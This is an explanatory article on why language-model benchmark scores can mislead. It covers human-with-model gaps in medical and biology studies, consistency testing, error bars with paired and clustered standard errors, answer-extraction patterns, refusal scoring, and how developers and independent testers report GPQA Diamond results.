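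Bean and colleagues at Oxford found a much larger gap in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked them to identify a relevant condition and decide what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use any source.

| | Models alone | People using the models |
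|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right kind of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group at identifying conditions or choosing care. Neither scores on medical exam questions nor the models' own accuracy on the scenarios predicted these failures. Working alone, the models were more accurate than their users by at least 60 percentage points at identifying conditions and at least 12 at choosing care. Three models are too few to show whether exam scores would rank models correctly for this use.

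None of the models in these two studies was a reasoning model. A newer model may be better at asking for missing information, which would narrow the gap, but an exam score wouldn't show this.

### When the model has to be right every time

Some uses require a model to be right every time. A program that processes invoices unattended is of limited use if it reads one invoice correctly and misreads a similar one the next day. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues at Google tested this kind of consistency with 136 groups of four closely related questions. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times.

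The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. On a stricter measure, which requires four correct tries on each of the four questions in a group, they averaged 85.8%. The second figure is not the models' accuracy on ordinary questions. If a model gets c of its six tries right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tries from c. This is 1 if all six tries are correct, 1/3 if five are, 1/15 if four are and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the group's score. A single mistake in 24 tries therefore leaves single-try accuracy at 95.8% but cuts the group's score from 1 to 1/3.

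If errors were random and independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 tries in a row right only about 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries and answered 97.5% of questions correctly on all four tries, so it must have got most questions right every time and a few wrong nearly every time. Repeating a question would reveal little about such a model's weaknesses, so an evaluator should also vary the question.

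Models that differ slightly in accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on the strict measure. Refusals account for 4.4 of those points. Counting refusals as failures is reasonable for a product that should answer harmless questions.

Raising the thinking level from low to high improved Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score from 63.1% to 80.5%. Its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks. A consistency check at one thinking level is therefore weak evidence about a product that uses another level.

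These scores don't measure how often the models fail on everyday requests, because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had got wrong and gave the models no tools. The 85.8% also has no human equivalent. People were right 90.8% of the time on one question from each group, but nobody answered all four questions four times.

### From biology questions to laboratory work

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners do practical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The researchers chose these models for their high scores on biology benchmarks. Participants spent eight weeks on tasks that represent the steps in making a virus from a known genetic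 sequence.

Four of the 77 people with access to the models (5%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (7%). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% would succeed with the models and 12% without.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested several of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, on a computer instead of in a laboratory. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, models alone scored 49.2% and experts without models scored 32.5%. Novices using the models scored only 25.3%, about half what the models scored alone. They still did far better across the study's benchmarks than novices who had only the internet.

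| | Novices without models | Novices with models |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-based biology tasks, adjusted average | About 5% | Over 17% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Laboratory: growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Laboratory: all core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The first two rows come from Zhang's study and the last two from Hong's. The studies had different participants and tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable. But the large gains on written questions did not carry over to the laboratory.

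The models may still have helped people in Hong's trial. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models also got further through most of the tasks.

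Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Some skills may also be easier to learn by watching someone, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Greater use of the models didn't predict success at growing cells, so encouraging people to use them more might not have helped.

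### Multiple-choice scores can still rank models well

A buyer who only needs to choose between models may not care that every score is too high. *TRUEBench* (2025) tests models on the kinds of requests people make to a productivity assistant. Its rankings of up to 31 models correlated above 0.9 with those from the multiple-choice benchmarks GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, but only 0.74 with those from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies.

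Larger comparisons also find strong agreement. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 combinations of model and reasoning setting on 12 benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. The rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks averaged 0.79. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or involve using tools. One of them, GDPval, compares models' work on professional tasks. A model's average score on the other 11 benchmarks accounted for about 77% of the variation in its score on one of these four. Those 11 include the other three, so exam-style scores alone might predict less.

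Epoch AI, a research organisation, found a similar median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median correlation between a benchmark and Epoch's index of general capability was 0.90, but that is weaker evidence than it looks because Epoch calculates the index from the same benchmarks.

Correlations like these can be high simply because newer models are better at almost everything. Suppose an evaluator tests five models from 2024 and five from 2026, and every newer model beats every older one on both the benchmark and the real task. Even if the benchmark ranks the models within each year in reverse order, ρ will still be 0.52. Most buyers choose between models of about the same age, so they need the correlation among those models.

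In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor behind the scores. After removing the date trend, Zhu looked for three factors. GPQA Diamond was closely tied to one of them and had almost no connection to the one most closely tied to GDPval. This suggests that GPQA Diamond may be a poor guide to professional work among models of the same age. But the analysis was exploratory, and the rule Zhu had chosen in advance supported only one factor.

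Rankings carry over less well when the benchmark differs from the intended use in an important way. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared benchmark scores with people's preferences among models that answer in Basque. The average score on Basque benchmarks correlated above 0.80 with those preferences, while Spanish benchmarks on average showed no correlation. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), models typically moved six or seven places between commonsense benchmarks and practical tasks, though most of the models were old. Some models also changed rank when Chandak's team kept the questions but removed the answer options.

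A test written for the intended use may be a better guide than a general one. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) had a language model write questions for 43 occupations. The resulting rankings of ten models correlated with GDPval's rankings for the same occupation at 0.67 on average. In most comparisons, the new tests predicted GDPval at least as well as existing general benchmarks did. The researchers estimate that their questions cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's.

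Scores may change from one test to another even when the ranking holds. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) describes a contest for AI agents in which the rankings on public and private planning tests were correlated, but average scores were 11.3 points lower on the private test. The public results could have been of some use to someone choosing the best planner, but would have misled someone who needed a minimum success rate.

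### Which error costs more

A score that is too high does the most harm when the test is meant to show that a model is fit for use. The hospital might approve a model that scores 93% when given answer options but is right only 80% of the time when pharmacists use it. The evaluator should therefore test the model under the conditions named in the claim.

A score that is too low does the most harm when the test is meant to rule out dangerous knowledge. The evaluator should then give the model every advantage a determined user could, including its highest thinking level, tools and several attempts. Scoring only direct answers would be a serious mistake, because anyone trying to misuse the model could let it reason.

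The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. In the version that Zhang's team used, each question has four to ten statements, and the model has to select all the correct ones and no others. Experts scored 22.2%. Suppose a developer decides that a model scoring below the experts needs no further safety testing. A model that scores 15% with direct answers and 35% with reasoning would wrongly skip that testing if the developer used only the direct-answer score.

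Showing the answer options may make the model look more knowledgeable than it would be without them. For this purpose, overestimating the model's knowledge is the safer error, since it mainly leads to unnecessary further testing. A low score is more reassuring if the model could both reason and see the options. But options can sometimes mislead a model, so the developer should also try the questions without them.

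A model with dangerous knowledge can also score low because it refuses to answer. Zhang and colleagues scored refusals as zero in one of their virology tasks. That is a fair way to score a product if its safeguards work, but it doesn't measure the model's knowledge. In the same study, 89.6% of the participants who used models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards.

A high score on a test like this is a reason to test further, but Hong's trial shows that it doesn't prove a model would enable a beginner to do dangerous laboratory work. The trial doesn't establish safety either, because it was too small to rule out a substantial benefit and used models from mid-2025.

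How much evidence a developer should demand depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, M the cost of releasing a dangerous model and R the cost of restricting a safe one. Releasing the model has an expected cost of pM, and restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)R. Restricting is cheaper when

p > R / (R + M)

If releasing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as restricting a safe one, the developer should restrict any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. Similarly, if approving an unfit model would be nine times as bad as rejecting a fit one, the hospital should approve a model only if it is more than 90% likely to be fit.

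A model can fail both kinds of test. Suppose it gets 35% on virology questions when it can reason and see the options, but only 20% when virologists ask it questions in their own words. The first score is too high for the developer to rule out dangerous knowledge, and the second is too low for the model to be fit to advise virologists.

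## Planning the sample and reporting the result

A model that scores 80% on GPQA Diamond has answered about 158 of 198 questions correctly. On another 198 questions of the same kind, it would probably have scored slightly higher or lower. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, allows for this by treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set. The standard error of the score is then

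√(A(1 − A)/n)

where A is the accuracy and n the number of questions. For 80% on 198 questions, this comes to √(0.8 × 0.2/198) = 0.028, or 2.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, so it runs from about 74% to 86%. The interval covers only luck, and doesn't allow for differences between exam questions and the ones users ask.

### Why pairing helps

The reasoning gap and the options gap are each a difference between two scores. If the model answers the same questions in both formats, an evaluator can measure the difference more precisely than the standard error of either score suggests. The table shows invented results for 200 questions.

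| | Right without options | Wrong without options |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with options** | 130 | 30 |
| **Wrong with options** | 10 | 30 |

The model scores 80% with options and 70% without, a gap of 10 points. Let b be the number of questions it got right only with options and c the number it got right only without. The gap is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which here is √38/200, or 3.1 points. The 95% interval therefore extends about 6 points either side, from 4 to 16.

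If the evaluator had used a different set of 200 questions for each format, the standard error would have been 4.3 points, and the interval would have extended 8.4 points either side of the estimate. Matching the precision of the paired result would have taken about 390 questions per format. Pairing helps because a hard question is usually hard in both formats. A sample with unusually many hard questions therefore lowers both scores, and most of the effect cancels in the difference.

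Comparing two models' options gaps takes more questions than measuring one. If each gap has a standard error of 3.1 points and their errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of 4.4 points. Gaps of 10 and 4 points could then easily differ by chance. The evaluator can often get a smaller standard error by calculating each model's gap on each question, subtracting one model's gap from the other's, and averaging the results.

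### Related questions

These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Suppose a medical benchmark describes 50 patients and asks four questions about each. A model that misunderstands one patient's illness may get all four wrong, so the 200 questions provide less information than 200 independent ones.

*Clustered* standard errors account for this. If d is the difference between formats on one question and d̄ is the average difference, the evaluator adds up d − d̄ within each group, squares each group's total, and adds the squares. The evaluator then takes the square root of that sum and divides it by n to get the standard error. For groups of m questions whose differences have a correlation of r, this is about √(1 + (m − 1)r) times the ordinary standard error. With four questions per patient and a correlation of 0.3, the interval in the example would widen from ±6 points to about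 ±8.

The correction for grouped questions can be much larger. Miller applied it to real results on DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Rewritten versions of one exam question also form a group.

Many published confidence intervals are probably too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is 50% too small, an interval reported as ±3 points should be ±6. *evalci* (2026) provides a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons, so evaluators don't have to program the corrections themselves.

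### How many questions and how many answers

Before the run, an evaluator should work out how small a gap the benchmark could detect. Let q be the share of questions on which the two formats give different results, and δ the true gap. Adapting Miller's formula, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level is about

n = 7.85(q − δ²)/δ²

If q is 20%, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 150 questions. A 5-point gap takes about 620, and a 3-point gap takes more than 1,700. At the same q, the smallest detectable gap is about 9 points on the full GPQA Diamond and about 11 points on the 126 questions that Chandak's graders found suitable for free-form answers. A small pilot gives a rough estimate of q.

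Asking each question several times also helps, but it reduces only the variance that comes from the model's answers changing between attempts. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two answers per question reduce the variance of the score by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. In a similar example with two models and 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Repetition would help less with a strong model that gets nearly the same questions right every time.

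When a model answers each question several times, the evaluator should average the scores for each question and calculate the standard error from those averages. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* page describes five attempts per question, or 990 replies for each model. Treating these as 990 separate questions could make the standard error less than half its proper size.

Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, just to make the results repeatable, because doing so can change the score. Suppose a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from one third to 100% across a set of true-or-false questions. Its expected accuracy is 67% at the normal temperature but 75% at zero, because the model then always gives its more probable answer.

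### Keeping the formats comparable

The multiple-choice and free-form runs should use the same model version, thinking level and token limit. Chandak and colleagues found that models wrote more when they saw options, so a tight limit may still cut off more multiple-choice replies and make the options gap look too small.

For each format, the evaluator should count right, wrong, unreadable, cut-off and refused answers separately. In the 200-question example, suppose that 12 of the 60 failures without options were unreadable, compared with one of the 40 failures with options. If all 13 replies contained the right answer, the gap would shrink from 10 points to 4.5. A person could check whether they did by reading them.

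### Finding the answer in the reply

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) show in *Right Answer, Wrong Score* that the answer-extraction method alone can change a score. They tested eight models with one to eight billion parameters. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, accuracy with a chain of thought was 57.6% when a program searched the replies for set patterns and 60.3% when a language model picked out the answers. The program found no answer in 8.2% of the replies. If those replies account for the whole difference, about a third of them contained the right answer.

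Using a language model to extract answers isn't a complete solution, because Molfese and colleagues found that these extractors also make systematic errors. Requiring a strict answer format makes extraction easier but can worsen the model's reasoning. Larger models probably follow format instructions more reliably than the small ones in this study.

Two independent testing companies publish the patterns they use to extract answers for GPQA Diamond. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page lists four, all of which require brackets around the letter. Artificial Analysis asks models to end with a line such as "Answer: A", and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists eight further patterns to try if that line is missing. The table shows the results of applying both sets, as printed, to four invented response endings.

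| End of the reply | Vals AI's patterns | Artificial Analysis' patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer is (C). | C | C |
| The correct answer is C. | No answer | C |
| The answer is therefore C. | No answer | "t", the letter after "answer is" |
| B) can't be right because (cut off) | No answer | B |

The stricter patterns miss some right answers, while the looser ones can turn an unfinished reply into a guess. Neither company publishes a count of such cases. In Vals AI's results, Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 34.85% despite writing about 13,600 tokens per question, while the older and smaller Mistral Small 3.1 scored 44.19% with about 1,700 tokens. Unreadable or cut-off replies seem a likely explanation, but readers can't check this without a count.

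Reading the answer letter from the model's probabilities avoids searching the reply for it, but the result can depend on tokenization. *Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense) found that accuracy could vary by up to 11% depending on how the evaluator tokenizes the space after "Answer:", and that this choice also changed the ranking of models.

### Refusals and substitute models

Claude Fable 5 refused many of Vals AI's questions, especially about biology and computer security. Vals AI had the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer those questions instead, according to its *Claude Fable 5* page. Together, the two models scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports a score of 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong.

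Opus therefore supplied nearly 38 points of the higher score. The higher score is appropriate for describing a product that passes refused questions to Opus, and the lower one for a product that doesn't. Neither score shows how well Fable would have answered the questions it refused. Vals AI's GPQA Diamond leaderboard lists the 93.18% under Fable's name without mentioning Opus.

According to Anthropic, Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so a report has to state which one the evaluator tested.

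### A reporting template

The entries below are invented, for an evaluator who measures both gaps.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and refusals | Exact version and test dates; 3 refusals, scored as wrong; no substitute model |
| Reasoning setting and budget | Thinking at HIGH; limit of 64,000 tokens in every format; 2 replies cut off |
| Direct answers | Requested with "give only the letter", thinking off; exact prompt and w attached |
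| Options during reasoning | Visible throughout the multiple-choice run; never shown in the free-form run |
| Answer extraction | Letter on the last "Answer:" line; 4 unreadable replies, scored as wrong |
| Grader for free-form answers | Model name, prompt and error rates on a sample that people also graded |
| Questions removed | 110 of 310 depended on their options; list attached; all scores use the other 200 |
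| Runs and uncertainty | 4 answers per question; options gap of 8 points, 95% interval 3 to 13, paired and clustered |

The evaluator should also publish the result for each question in each format, if the benchmark's licence permits. Other people can then calculate paired intervals, remove questions they consider faulty, or compare the model with one they have tested themselves.

### What developers reported in autumn 2026

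OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra still included GPQA Diamond, with scores of 96.0% for Astra, 95.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 93.7% for Claude Opus 5. Astra's lead over Gemini is one or two questions, and a score of 96% on this benchmark has a standard error of 1.4 points. The announcement gives no error bars, so readers can't tell whether the lead is due to chance.

OpenAI describes its scores as "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result from any thinking level. Taking the maximum tends to raise the score by selecting lucky runs. Suppose a model's result is fixed on 188 of the 198 questions and it has an even chance on each of the other ten. If four thinking levels were equally good, the best of four single runs would beat the average by about 0.8 points, more than Astra's lead over Gemini. Averaging several runs at each level would reduce this effect. OpenAI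 may have done so, since the 94.6% it reports for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't correspond to a whole number of questions, but the announcement doesn't give the number of runs.

Google DeepMind's results table for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon has no row for GPQA, MMLU or MMLU-Pro. Most of its rows cover coding, computer use and other agent work. In February, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* stated that the company averages several trials on smaller benchmarks, but not how many, and that it generally takes other companies' scores from those companies' publications. Tables compiled this way can compare scores obtained with different prompts and answer-extraction methods.

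### What independent testers reported

Testers are moving away from multiple choice too. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index in September 2026, and none of the nine tests in the November version is multiple choice. It still runs GPQA Diamond separately, along with a multilingual version of MMLU and a ten-option benchmark with images, but has retired MMLU-Pro. Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models because scores are close to the maximum.

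| GPQA Diamond | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Artificial Analysis | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning setting | Best result at any effort | Chain of thought, with the developer's maximum output limit | Some entries name a setting |
| Options visible during reasoning | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Answer extraction | Not stated | Published | Published |
| Answers per question | Not stated | Not stated | Probably two |
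| Count of unreadable replies | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Free-form score on the same questions | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Vals AI probably scores two answers per question. It describes two prompts, one with solved examples and one without, and many of its scores are possible only with a total of 396 answers. For example, 95.20% is 377 out of 396.

Readers can't calculate an options gap from any of the three. Vals AI lists some models with thinking on and off, but those scores don't give a reasoning gap, because Vals AI asked for step-by-step reasoning in both settings and the "Nonthinking" score is therefore not a direct-answer score. For example, a September 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 81.57% under "Nonthinking" and 76.52% under "Thinking", and used about 6,300 tokens per question in both cases.

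Independent testing can confirm a developer's score without showing how much the answer options helped the model. Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA Diamond scores with its own results. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch measured 84.8%, with a standard error of 2.6 points. Epoch's scores for Qwen 3 and an older Mistral model were also within one standard error of their developers' figures. This is good evidence that the developers reported those scores accurately. But if both sides let the models see the options while reasoning, as is usual, both scores include the same help from the options.
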